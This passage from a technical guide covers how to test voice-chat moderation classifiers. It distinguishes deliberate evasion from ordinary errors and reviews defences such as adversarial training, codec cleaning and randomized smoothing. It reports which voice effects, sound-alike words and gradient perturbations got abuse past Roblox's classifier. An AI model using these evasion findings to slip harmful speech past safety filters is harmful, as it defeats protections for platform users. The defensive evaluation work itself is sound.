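3. Run the classifier on the original, if there is one. A miss on the original means that the model would have failed anyway, so the failure is an ordinary error even if the speaker was also trying to evade the filter. If the classifier catches the original, try to reproduce the clip with ordinary effects, then compare any remaining noise with random noise of the same power.

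4. Look for known effects and sound-alike words. Ring modulation or a substituted word can explain how the clip got through, but a user-made evasion also requires intent. A switch to the effect just after a block supports that verdict, while years of using the same robot voice count against it. Without evidence of intent, the evaluator can name the effect but not the kind of failure.

5. Run several fragility tests and check for traces that listeners miss. The comparison group should be ordinary errors by the same classifier on similar recordings, not clean clips that it got right. A flag raises the probability of a computed perturbation, and a clear result lowers it, but only for attackers who did not prepare for those tests.

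6. If two or more explanations are still plausible, record the verdict as "undetermined" and list them. Forcing a choice would usually turn fragile ordinary errors into supposed attacks.

The classification of the three recordings of "Get lost, you worthless idiot" would often depend on the evidence available. From the sound alone, Tuesday's voice changer is easy to recognise, but the player's reason for using it is not. Monday's noisy clip and Wednesday's altered one both score 0.35, and both might cross the threshold of 0.5 after a little compression, so either could be classified as undetermined. If the evaluator obtains the clean version of Wednesday's recording, a comparison with random noise should identify the computed perturbation. Monday's clip has no clean version, because the television was already on when the player spoke.

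## How should a whole set of failures be divided by cause?

For some clips, an evaluator cannot determine the cause of the failure, however closely they examine the clip. A set of test clips is easier, because the evaluator can alter every clip in a known way and count the extra failures. If a classifier misses 20 of 100 insults when they are unaltered and 60 of the same 100 after distortion, the distortion has added about 40 failures. Clips collected from a live platform need different methods, because the evaluator does not know whether or how they were altered.

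### Four error rates on the same clips

The evaluator starts with recordings of clear abuse and has listeners confirm the words and the label. The evaluator then runs the classifier on the same clips in four conditions.

In the first condition, nobody alters the clips, so the share the classifier misses is its ordinary error rate. In the second, each clip gets one everyday edit, such as reverb or a pitch shift, at a strength people use. The evaluator can take these strengths from the default settings of popular voice changers, but has to fix them before seeing any scores. Wang and colleagues chose theirs with a grid search, so their results may partly belong to the third condition, in which a program tries a set number of edits of the same kinds on each clip and keeps any that makes the classifier miss it. In the fourth, a gradient attack uses the model's internals to change the audio samples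 directly.

Listeners then check the altered clips. A clip counts as a failure only if the classifier misses it but listeners still understand it and give it the same label. If an edit makes a clip unintelligible, the clip stays in the total as a non-failure, because removing it would leave a different set of clips in each condition. For the gradient attack, the evaluator adjusts the size of the change until listeners understand about as many clips as they did after the everyday edits.

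The table shows invented results for 200 clips.

| Condition | Clips missed | Error rate | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 40 | 20% | |
| One everyday edit | 70 | 35% | 15 points from editing |
| Best of 20 everyday edits | 120 | 60% | 25 points from searching |
| Gradient attack, 20 steps | 150 | 75% | 15 points from access to the model |

In this example, searching adds more failures than either editing or access to the model. The platform would gain more from limiting repeated attempts than from keeping the model's weights secret, though an attacker who has the weights can search without querying the platform.

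The last difference is the hardest to interpret because the attacker gains both gradients and the freedom to alter every sample. An extra condition in which the attacker uses gradients to choose among the everyday edits can separate the two effects, as Dettmer and colleagues did with their filters. The difference can also be negative if the gradient attack is limited to very quiet changes and the edits are not. A negative difference would not mean that access to the model is useless, since an attacker with access can still use the everyday edits.

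The third condition finds the best edit for each clip separately, so it doesn't measure how well a single edit would work if players shared it as a tip. To estimate that, the evaluator can find the single edit that works best on half the clips, then measure the classifier's error rate when that edit is applied to the other half.

### Keeping the comparison fair

All four conditions need the same clips, because some insults are harder to detect than others. If the untouched clips are clear studio speech and the edited ones come from cheap headsets, the difference in error rates includes the effect of the headsets.

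The threshold must also stay the same for edited clips, because a platform doesn't know in advance which clips someone has edited. The evaluator should set it on untouched harmless clips. The harmless clips are worth editing too, because edits can also change the number of false alarms. If reverb lowers every score, the classifier misses more abuse but raises fewer false alarms. An edit that scrambles the scores could increase both kinds of error.

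The number of tries matters because a search keeps any success and discards the failed tries, as the earlier calculation with 50 tries showed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem in tests of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its rules. They compare it to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for a new treatment and after three years for the old one. A large enough trial would find a statistically significant difference, but that wouldn't show that the new treatment is better. Similarly, the success rates for one try and for the best of many tries measure different things, and testing more clips doesn't make them comparable.

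Chouldechova and colleagues say success rates can be compared only if the quantities being measured are comparable and the measurements capture them accurately. An audio test can fail the second condition if it counts every edited clip that the classifier misses as an evasion, even though listeners would no longer hear an insult in some of them.

Tries in a gradient attack and in a search through edits aren't exactly comparable, because each gradient step also requires a backward pass through the network. The evaluator can still give both methods the same number of model runs and report the error rates after, say, one, five and 20 tries. Those rates show whether one method is better throughout or only catches up after many tries.

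### Clips that the model had already missed

Wang and colleagues' main test left out the clips that each system had missed before the edit, which changes what the error rate means. Three numbers are needed to get from such a rate to the share of all clips that get through:

error after the edit = e · (1 − r) + (1 − e) · c

Here e is the error rate on untouched clips, c is the share of flagged clips that the classifier misses after the edit, and r is the share of previously missed clips that it catches after the edit. If e is 20%, c is 50% and r is zero, the error rate after the edit is 60%. If r is 50% instead, the error rate is 50%, so the edit adds 30 percentage points rather than 40.

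Leaving out the clips that a classifier missed before the edit can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose one flags 95 of 100 unedited insults and loses 30% of those after the edit, while another flags 50 and loses 20%. The second looks more robust, but it misses 60 of the edited insults and the first misses about 34, assuming neither flags an edited insult that it missed in the original.

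Testing only clips that the classifier flagged before the edit can also make a harmless edit look harmful. Some clips score so close to the threshold that any small change can move them across it in either direction. If an edit makes the classifier miss two clips and catch two others that it had missed before, the overall error rate stays the same, but this test records only the two new misses.

### Roblox's classifier before retraining

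Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Roblox's open classifier on edited clips, after first testing the original model. An outsider can use the results of that first test to attempt part of the stepwise comparison. Unlike the main test, it apparently included clips that the model missed even when they were unedited.

For most edits, the researchers had 100 clips each of insults, pornographic speech and harmless speech, and put 20% of each group into the test set. Each error rate is therefore calculated from 20 clips, except for pitch shifts, which have 40 clips per category, and sound-alike words, which have 60.

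The published results do not include an error rate for unedited clips. But panning and compression both produced error rates of 20% on insults and 35% on pornographic speech, and in the main test these two edits had almost no effect on the research model. The simplest explanation is that they had no effect here either, and that the classifier misses about 20% of the insults and 35% of the pornographic clips when they are unedited. Because these baseline rates are inferred, the differences in the table below are estimates.

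| Edit | Error on insults | Points above 20% | Error on pornographic speech | Points above 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panning | 20% | 0 | 35% | 0 |
| Compression | 20% | 0 | 35% | 0 |
| Echo | 20% | 0 | 60% | 25 |
| Speed change | 25% | 5 | 50% | 15 |
| Added noise | 35% | 15 | 60% | 25 |
| Reverb | 35% | 15 | 50% | 15 |
| Tremolo | 40% | 20 | 80% | 45 |
| Distortion | 60% | 40 | 65% | 30 |
| Pitch shift | 60% | 40 | 77.5% | 42.5 |
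| Sound-alike words and accents | 95% | 75 | 41.7% | 6.7 |
| Ring modulation | 95% | 75 | 100% | 65 |
| Bass boost | 100% | 80 | 100% | 65 |

On this reading, distortion accounts for about 40 of its 60 points on insults, and the other 20 would be ordinary errors on clips that happened to be distorted. Likewise, if a distorted insult gets past a similar classifier on a live platform, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the plain version would have got through too.

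Bass boost got every clip of insults and pornographic speech through. It adds 80 points on insults and 65 on pornographic speech because a larger share of the pornographic clips already got through without it, so the difference does not show that it works better on insults.

The row for sound-alike words combines failures with different causes. A third of those clips replaced an offensive word with a similar one, and the rest were synthetic speech in an Indian or a Singaporean accent. The classifier caught only three of the 60 insults tested. If the test clips were split in the same proportions, it missed at least 37 of the 40 accented ones. Such misses would be ordinary errors if the speaker really had one of these accents.

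The main test gives another possible error rate for the untouched clips of 6%, since the research model flagged 94 of 100 insults before any edit. If that was the same model under the same conditions, distortion would account for 54 points instead of 40. At that error rate, a classifier would miss four or more of 20 clips only about 3% of the time, so the panning result would be somewhat surprising.

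However, the research model in the main test missed 28.7% of the insults with sound-alike words and 58.5% of the ring-modulated ones, compared with 95% for both here. Such large gaps suggest that the two tests used different models, clips or settings. They also weaken the earlier explanation that the research model did well on sound-alike words because it was Roblox's classifier, which scores the sound directly.

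### How far to trust a difference based on 20 clips

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The classifier missed 12 of 20 insults with distortion, an interval of 39% to 78%, and 4 of 20 with panning, an interval of 8% to 42%. These intervals come from Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual textbook formula.

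The slight overlap between the intervals does not settle whether the difference is real. If the two edits were applied to different clips, a standard test gives about a 2% chance of a gap this large when the true rates are equal. If they were applied to the same 20 clips, a paired test is better because it compares each clip with itself.

Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, used an exact paired test to compare two music classifiers, and it works equally well for two edits. The evaluator ignores every clip that the classifier got right under both edits or wrong under both. Suppose b clips remain, and the classifier missed a of them only after distortion. If the edits were equally harmful, each of these clips would be like a coin toss, so the chance of at least a misses on the distortion side is

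P = [C(b, a) + C(b, a + 1) + … + C(b, b)] ÷ 2ᵇ

C(*b*, *a*) is the number of ways to choose *a* clips from *b*. Doubling P allows for a difference in either direction. The result depends heavily on how the individual clips changed, which the published error rates don't show.

| Missed only after distortion | Missed only after panning | Chance of a difference this large if the edits are equally harmful |
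|---|---|---|
| 8 clips | 0 clips | 0.8% |
| 10 clips | 2 clips | 3.9% |
| 12 clips | 4 clips | 7.7% |

All three rows are consistent with 12 misses after distortion and four after panning. In the first row, distortion only adds misses. In the last, distortion also makes the classifier catch every insult it had missed after panning, which seems unlikely but is possible. Publishing the result for each clip would resolve the question without further tests.

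An interval for the difference itself is also useful. If m clips are newly missed, r are newly caught and there are n clips in total, the difference is (m − r)/n and its standard error is roughly

√(m + r − (m − r)²/n) ÷ n

With only 20 clips, the 40 points added by distortion have a 95% interval of about 19 to 61, even in the most favourable case, where eight clips are newly missed and none newly caught. The same pattern in 400 clips would narrow the interval to between 35 and 45 points. The 15 points for added noise amount to three clips and could easily be chance, and the five points for a speed change are a single clip. The results for bass boost and ring modulation are strong enough to hold despite the small sample.

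### Clever Hans and the ballroom classifier

Even a reliable difference doesn't show what the classifier was using. Music classification researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2014, using changes that should not affect the right answer.

Sturm (2014), in *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"*, uses "horse" for a system that seems to perform a difficult task but works by using irrelevant cues. The name comes from Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was responding to small, unconscious movements by the people asking the questions, and failed when nobody present knew the answer. In *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, Sturm describes one such system, which recognised seven dance rhythms with 88% accuracy. Each rhythm in its test recordings went with a particular tempo,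 and slight changes of tempo reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing.

Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, tested a neural network on the same kind of task. The network correctly labelled 190 of 206 recordings of ballroom music. Sturm then changed either the pitch or the speed of each recording, leaving the other unchanged. Pitch shifts of up to 16% had little effect, but lengthening or shortening the recordings by around 5%, or 1.5 seconds in a 30-second clip, reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Speed changes of a similar size could also correct all 16 of its original mistakes.

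In this experiment, Sturm searched for an error on each recording by changing its speed in steps of 1% until the network's answer changed. When Sturm also applied 32 fixed speed changes of up to 15% to every recording, the network still labelled about 47% of the altered cha-chas as cha-chas. A small change chosen for each recording thus caused more errors than larger changes applied to all of them, and the third condition measures this difference.

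To test tempo more directly, Sturm then played the network regular bursts of noise, which have a tempo but no melody or instruments. The network assigned dances to many of them with high confidence. When Sturm set all the cha-cha, jive and tango recordings to about 130 beats a minute, the network classified every one as a tango.

Whether tempo is an irrelevant cue depends on what the labels mean. Official rules for dance competitions specify a tempo for each dance, so a system that suggests music for dancers may reasonably use it, but a system meant to recognise rhythmic patterns should not. Moderation raises the same issue when a voice effect turns a threat into a joke. Before running the test, the evaluator has to decide which changes preserve the label, because otherwise any failure could be explained away afterwards.

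Gouyon and colleagues applied the approach to three systems that detect singing in music. They split each recording into 96 frequency bands and turned some down by at most 20 dB. By choosing filters for individual recordings, they could lower every system's performance to chance or raise it almost to perfection. They could also make any of the systems perform significantly better than any other. In a listening test, 152 people detected singing correctly in about 98% of clips, with no significant difference between original and filtered music.

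A ranking of classifiers can reflect the evaluator's choice of edits rather than differences in robustness. Edits found by searching against one classifier tend to make that classifier look worst. The evaluator should test every classifier on the same fixed edits, or run a separate search against each one with the same number of tries.

Gouyon and colleagues distinguish their test from an ordinary robustness test, which measures how much performance drops under difficult conditions. They wanted to know whether the original score was evidence of the ability it was supposed to measure. But their searches leave some doubt about the cause, because a program that picks a new filter for each recording can exploit many small weaknesses. Its success doesn't show that one irrelevant cue explains the original score.

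Results are easier to interpret when every recording is changed in the same way. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, used pitch shifts to test whether a genre classifier depended on how the instruments were tuned. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, removed everything below 20 Hz, the lower limit of human hearing, from a widely used collection of 1,000 recordings. They trained 3,840 genre classifiers and tested each on the same recordings with and without this inaudible sound.

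Average recall fell by almost ten percentage points, but most of the loss was in classifiers that used one family of sound features. Those classifiers lost between 41% and 57% of their recall, while the others lost less than 4%. Hip-hop was the least affected genre, although it is the one where very deep bass seems most likely to matter, so it is unlikely that the classifiers were using deep bass as a genuine sign of genre.

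The researchers also removed test recordings by artists who appeared in the training data, which lowered average recall by 8.5 points. For the classifiers that were sensitive to inaudible sound, making both changes together lowered recall by less than the sum of the two separate losses. Recordings by one artist often share the same equipment, so the two cues probably overlap. The effects of edits to speech can overlap in the same way. If reverb alone adds 15 points of error, noise alone adds 15 and both together add 20, neither has a fixed share of the total. Whichever the evaluator applies first accounts for 15 points, and the other accounts for 5.

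Sturm's approach would also help explain why bass boost got every insult past Roblox's classifier. The model may depend on the balance between low and high frequencies. It may instead be affected by overall volume, because boosting the bass makes the clip louder and Roblox's sample code doesn't normalise the volume by default. An evaluator could boost the bass and then restore the original volume, and separately raise the volume without changing the balance. If restoring the volume brought the error rate back to about 20%, volume would be the better explanation.

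Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, treat adversarial attacks as another way to find what a system relies on. Using gradients can reveal cues that nobody thought to test, but the resulting changes to the audio are harder to describe than a change like "5% faster".

### Sampling the failures of a live system

The first difficulty on a live platform is finding the failures, because the abuse the classifier misses is mixed in with millions of harmless clips. Roblox's figures for English imply that about 1% of unflagged test clips contain abuse. If live chat were similar, people would have to listen to nearly 10,000 unflagged clips to find 100 misses.

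Sampling more heavily from clips that score just below the threshold saves work, as long as the evaluator corrects for it by weighting each miss by the number of clips that each reviewed clip represents. Suppose 10,000 clips score between 0.2 and 0.5, and 990,000 score below 0.2. Reviewers listen to 1,000 from each group and find 60 misses in the first and two in the second. Each miss counts as 10 in the first group and 990 in the second, so the estimates are 600 and 1,980 misses.

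More than three-quarters of the estimated misses therefore come from the group where reviewers found only two. The estimate for that group is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 240 to 7,200 misses. But studying only the 62 clips that reviewers found would be badly misleading, because a strong voice effect may push an insult's score close to zero, while an ordinary error's score stays near the threshold.

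User reports cost less to collect but have their own biases. The target of an insult has a reason to report it, while friends swearing at each other usually don't. People may also fail to report a disguised insult because they didn't understand it. The number of reports can rise or fall without any change in the classifier. In a February 2026 safety update, Roblox (2026) announced changes to its reporting tools and penalties for minor chat violations. Either could affect how often people report abuse or try to disguise it.

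The decision sequence for single clips will leave the cause of some sampled clips undetermined. Those clips should stay in the totals. If 40 of 200 misses are clearly user-made evasions and 65 are undetermined, the share of user-made evasions is between 20% and 52.5%. Dropping the undetermined clips would give about 30%, which is correct only if evasions are as common among those clips as among the rest.

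### Repeated attempts by the same account

The best public evidence on repeated attempts concerns text. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues recorded 336 hours of public chat in four Roblox games during 2024 and 2025, collecting about 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had blocked all or part of 88,273 of them, or 4.3%.

To study evasion, the researchers picked 94 users whose messages Roblox had blocked and read 12,612 messages. These users split words across several messages, changed spellings, used code words and tried variations until one got through. According to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*, one user tried several spellings of "Discord", another chat service, before finding a description that the filter allowed. A small group of users sent most of the blocked messages.

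A run of different spellings is stronger evidence of intent than a single altered spelling, which may be a typing mistake. Similarly, a voice platform could check whether an account repeats a blocked phrase with a new effect or pronunciation. It could also count how many attempts users make before their first success, which would help the evaluator set a realistic number of attempts for the search condition.

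Clips from the same account are not independent, and this affects the confidence intervals. If every account contributes k clips and the correlation between them is ρ, then n clips provide about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With 200 misses from 20 accounts, ten from each, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is about 36. The evaluator should also count accounts as well as clips, since one persistent player with a favourite voice changer could otherwise make that effect look widespread.

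The audit can't show how common evasion is or how often it succeeds, because it included only people whom the filter had caught at least once. Someone whose disguise always worked would never have entered the group. Suppose a user sends ten abusive messages and the filter blocks each one with the same probability. A clumsy evader whose messages are each blocked with 50% probability will almost certainly be caught at least once, but a skilled one, at 2%, has only an 18% chance of being caught and included in the study. The only way to find the rest is to check a random sample of unflagged clips, which takes far more listening.

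The recordings also predate a change to the filter. In March 2026, Roblox (2026) said that it now sends messages with uncertain classifications to larger language models, and that the filter is better at detecting letters replaced with numbers or symbols. The audit may still describe how people respond to being blocked, but the particular tricks it recorded may no longer work.

### What a failure report should state

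A report on a set of failures should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the comparison:

- The version of the classifier, the date of the test, the threshold, and the false-positive rate on untouched harmless clips.
- The source of the clips, how the evaluator selected them, whether the speech was real or synthetic, and the speakers' languages and accents.
- How many people listened to each clip, how well they recovered the important words, and how far they agreed on the label.
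- The error rate on untouched clips, including those left out of later tests.
- The exact settings of every edit, where those settings came from, and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing any scores.
- The number of tries per clip in each search, and the result of the best edit on clips that played no part in choosing it.
- For gradient attacks, which model supplied the gradients, how large the changes were, how many steps the attack took, and how many of the altered clips stayed intelligible.
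- For each pair of conditions, how many clips the classifier missed in both, in only the first, in only the second, and in neither, with a confidence interval for the difference.
- For live data, the sampling rate in each range of scores, the number of accounts, the number of attempts per account where known, and whether the sample includes people whom the classifier had never caught.
- The number of clips whose cause is undetermined, and the explanations that remain possible for them.

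## Which defences work, and does protection against one kind cover the other?

Researchers have usually tested models trained on voice effects only on voice effects, and defences against computed perturbations only on computed perturbations. A platform that faces both needs to know how well each defence works against the alterations it was designed for, what drawbacks it has, and whether it helps with anything else.

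### Training on edited clips

The most direct defence against voice effects is to add edited clips to the training data under their original labels. A classifier trained on enough ring-modulated insults labelled as abuse should learn to recognise abuse in a metallic voice. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Roblox's open classifier this way on roughly 900 clips, using the same kinds of edit they later tested. The table shows the error rates before and after fine-tuning for six of the twelve edits.

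| Edit | Insults missed | Pornographic speech missed | Harmless speech flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panning | 20% → 0% | 35% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Pitch shift | 60% → 7.5% | 77.5% → 2.5% | 0% → 7.5% |
| Distortion | 60% → 5% | 65% → 0% | 0% → 5% |
| Sound-alike words and accents | 95% → 11.7% | 41.7% → 1.7% | 1.7% → 6.7% |
| Ring modulation | 95% → 5% | 100% → 15% | 5% → 10% |
| Bass boost | 100% → 40% | 100% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

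This is a large improvement for so little training data, but the paper's abstract overstates it by describing the remaining error rate as "nearly 0%". Nearly all the rates ended at 15% or less, but the retrained model still missed 8 of the 20 insults with bass boost, so the true miss rate for such clips is probably between 22% and 61%. The same model caught 19 of 20 pornographic clips with bass boost, so the effect evidently leaves enough of the speech for a classifier to use.

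The abstract also omits the results for harmless clips. If the test set was composed as the paper describes, missed insults fell from 171 to 22 out of 300, while harmless clips wrongly flagged rose from 4 to 12. An increase that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the increase is real, the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 4%, which at Roblox's peak of 10,000 requests a second would mean about 400 wrong flags a second instead of 100. The retrained model may miss less abuse simply because it flags more clips of every kind. To rule this out, an evaluator would reset the threshold after retraining so that both versions flag the same share of harmless clips, then compare how much abuse they miss.

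Another reason for caution is that retraining cut the errors on panned insults from 20% to zero, even though panning barely changes the sound. Part of the overall gain therefore probably came from the model adapting to the synthetic voices and the style of the test sentences rather than to the effects. The researchers report balancing the categories in the training and test sets, but they don't report keeping different edits of the same sentence from appearing in both.

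The test also included only edits that were in the training data. The results therefore don't show how the retrained model would respond if a player found that ring modulation had stopped working and switched to a chorus effect. An evaluator could find out by leaving out each effect in turn, retraining the model on the rest, and testing it on the omitted effect.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the same idea but computes the altered clips against the model while it is learning. The developer looks for weights that make this quantity small:

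average over the training clips of [ the largest L(x + δ, y) for any δ within the limit ε ]

An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the most harmful change δ to each clip, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered clips. The attack has to run again after every adjustment, because the old changes are no longer the most harmful ones for the new weights. With a 10-step attack, training takes about eleven times as many passes through the network as usual.

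Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, adversarially trained a network to tell 251 speakers apart. An ordinary version of the network correctly identified 99.1% of unaltered recordings, but none after a 100-step PGD attack that changed each sample by at most 0.002. The adversarially trained version identified 95.7% of unaltered recordings and 53.8% of attacked ones. Its accuracy on attacked recordings fell to 47% when the researchers tuned the attack's step size. An attack with no fixed size limit still succeeded every time, but it needed a change about 19 dB louder.

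Adversarial training had no effect on an attack called Kenansville, which uses signal processing to take a recording apart and rebuild it without some of its components. Kenansville uses only the system's decisions and no gradients, so it resembles a searched edit more than a computed perturbation. The network identified 0.03% of these recordings correctly with or without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues then added Kenansville recordings to the training data, but this didn't help and made the network noticeably worse on ordinary speech. The altered recordings had an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of only 9 dB, so the edit may have removed much of what identifies a speaker. Wang and colleagues had far more success with training on edits, but their classifier had to recognise abuse rather than speakers, and most of their effects leave the words intact.

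Results on speech recognisers show the same pattern. Nafez and colleagues' defence worked well against the kind of attack it was trained on, while adversarially trained versions of Whisper still failed against Liao and colleagues' vocoder attack. Training makes a model robust to the changes it covers and to similar ones, but it didn't cover the changes that vocoder and signal-processing attacks make to the sound.

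### Cleaning the sound first

Developers who don't want to retrain a model can process each recording before the model receives it, to try to destroy the perturbation while keeping the speech. Detectors also rely on the perturbation being fragile, but they compare the processed recording with the original, whereas this defence acts on the processed version.

Chen and colleagues tested 22 such transformations on speaker recognition, including rounding, smoothing, filters, added noise and seven kinds of compression. Many worked well against attackers who didn't know about them. With added random noise, for example, the system correctly identified 81% of recordings under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with none without the defence. Most of the defences became ineffective when attackers knew about them and adapted. For transformations involving chance, the adapted attack averaged its gradients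 over many random draws. For those involving rounding, which has no useful gradient, it calculated gradients as if the sound had passed through unchanged.

Some forms of compression held up better. MP3 can use a constant bit rate, which spends the same amount of data on every second, or a variable one, which spends more where listeners would notice a loss. An attack that stops at the smallest sufficient change got past variable-rate MP3 with a change at most about 4 dB louder than before, but needed one 18 dB louder for constant-rate MP3. The researchers attribute this to the attack's crude assumption that compression leaves the sound unchanged, which is less accurate for a constant rate. They expect an attack with a better approximation to do more damage.

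A 2026 study tests that expectation on neural codecs, which compress speech with a trained network. The encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A second codebook approximates what the first one missed, and so on for each further codebook. A decoder then rebuilds the sound from the chosen entries. Adding codebooks makes the copy more accurate, so a faint perturbation that may be lost with few codebooks is preserved with many.

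Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, placed three neural codecs in front of two speech recognisers. The table shows word error rates under a PGD attack that did not account for the codec and changed each sample by at most 0.001, in recordings with a peak amplitude of 1. With no attack and no codec, the rates were 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for Wav2Vec 2.0.

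| Cleaning step | Whisper (base) | Wav2Vec 2.0 (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs removed most of the damage. At the very low bit rates used here, MP3 and Opus made Wav2Vec perform worse than it did under the attack alone.

The researchers then ran the standard adaptive attack, which again assumes that the codec leaves the sound unchanged. Even with changes five times as large, Whisper's error rate behind EncodEC was 7.1%, lower than the 10.5% in the table. This is suspicious, because an attacker who knows about the codec can always use the attack that ignores it. If the informed attack does less damage, it has failed, and its result is not evidence of a strong defence.

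Prescott and colleagues therefore built an attack that takes the codebooks into account. During the search, it replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all the entries:

weight of entry j = exp(−dⱼ² / τ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all entries)

Here dⱼ is the distance from the sound's numbers to entry j. A large τ spreads the weight over many entries, which gives the attack a smooth slope to follow. The attack gradually lowers τ until nearly all the weight falls on the nearest entry, as it does in the real codec. This attack did much more damage than the standard adaptive attack at small and medium numbers of codebooks. A medium number had looked like the best setting under the simple attack, but that advantage largely disappeared. The researchers don't claim their attack is the strongest possible, so the codecs may be weaker still.

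None of these tests included a voice effect. A good codec is designed to reproduce what people can hear, so it should reproduce a ring-modulated voice as faithfully as an ordinary one. Cleaning can also cause mistakes. Opus compression after reverb pushed Resemble AI's detector towards calling genuine speech fake.

### A guarantee from random noise

Adaptive attacks keep overturning defences because a test only covers the attacks that somebody thought of. Randomized smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the answer is the same for nearly every noisy copy, no small change to the original can overturn the vote. The guarantee covers every change whose length is below

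R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. σ is the typical size of the noise on each sample, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to find the distance to the nearest error, and here it gives the minimum distance to any error.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applied randomized smoothing to one-second spoken keywords and five-second environmental sounds, using 10,000 noisy copies of each recording. In the strongest setting for keywords, the smoothed classifier was correct with some guarantee on 92.1% of clips, and the median guarantee covered changes about 66 dB below the signal. For environmental sounds, the figures were 65.5% and 73 dB.

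These guarantees only cover changes far smaller than those made by the attacks described earlier. A perturbation at 27 dB, the level in Nafez and colleagues' experiments, is 39 dB louder than the guarantee for keywords allows, or roughly ninety times larger in amplitude. A pitch shift, if measured as an added change, is about as powerful as the speech, which makes its amplitude some 2,000 times larger than the guarantee allows.

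Louder noise would extend the guarantee, but not far enough. When all 10,000 copies agree, the cautious estimate p is 0.9993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.2. The median guarantee in the study is 3.2σ, so the vote was already unanimous for at least half the clips. One second of noise has a length of about 126σ, so even a unanimous vote guarantees safety only against changes about 40 times smaller than the noise, or 32 dB quieter. The noise in this test was 34 dB below the speech, which puts the guarantee 66 dB below the speech. Guaranteeing safety at 27 dB would require noise about 5 dB louder than the speech, or three times as powerful, and a keyword classifier is unlikely to be of much use in that much noise. Using more copies would hardly help, because Φ⁻¹(p) rises very slowly as extra copies bring p closer to 1.

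The guarantee also covers only changes made at the point where the program adds the noise. Adding noise to the log-mel spectrogram produced a slightly higher certified accuracy on environmental sounds (68.4%), but that guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram, not to the recording. When the program cut off samples outside the normal range after adding the noise, accuracy on keywords at the mildest noise level fell from 92.3% to 80.1%. Park and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report exactly where they add the noise and what happens to the sound afterwards. Certification also takes a lot of computation, since certifying every clip with 10,000 copies at Roblox's peak load would require about 100 million model runs a second.

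Smoothing can still help in practice at levels where it guarantees nothing. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) briefly tests it on the base version of Whisper. Moderate noise lowered the word error rate from 90.3% to 35.6% under a PGD attack at 35 dB, but raised it from 3.4% to 9.6% on unaltered speech. More noise raised both error rates.

### Does robustness to one kind carry over to the other?

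In their main experiment, Olivier and Raj tested whether a recogniser that copes well with ordinary noise also copes with computed noise. They compared two models of similar design. OpenAI trained the first, Whisper, on a large and varied collection of recordings, and it is known for working in bad conditions. The second, from the SpeechBrain toolkit, was trained only on audiobooks.

| Word error rate | SpeechBrain model | Whisper (small) | Whisper (large) |
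|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| White noise as powerful as the speech | 89.1% | 52.0% | 32.6% |
| Computed change at 35 dB | 75.9% | 75.4% | 45.3% |

The small version of Whisper is the fairest comparison because it is closest in size. Its varied training helped it a lot in white noise but hardly at all against the attack. Even the large version made more errors with the attack's computed change than with white noise about 3,000 times as powerful. Olivier and Raj point out that such an attack could get hateful recordings past an upload filter that relies on transcripts.

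Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) extend the comparison to voice effects in *Speech Robust Bench*, which tests recognisers under 114 conditions, including accents, echo, changes of pitch and speed, bass boost and tremolo. The figures for effects and for all ordinary conditions measure added word errors, adjusted for how badly each condition degrades the sound, so they aren't plain percentages. The figures for attacks are the percentage points added to the word error rate. Lower is better throughout.

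| Recogniser | Voice effects | All ordinary conditions | Attack computed for each clip | One perturbation for all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (large) | 2.8 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet CTC | 9.6 | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Whisper (base) | 22.5 | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (large) | 24.1 | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Whisper (large) did best of the English recognisers on voice effects and on ordinary conditions overall, while Wav2Vec (large) did worst. But Wav2Vec did best against attacks computed for each clip. A platform that tested recognisers only on ordinary conditions, or only on these attacks, could choose one that does poorly on the other. Wav2Vec's advantage also doesn't extend to universal perturbations, where it did worst of the four.

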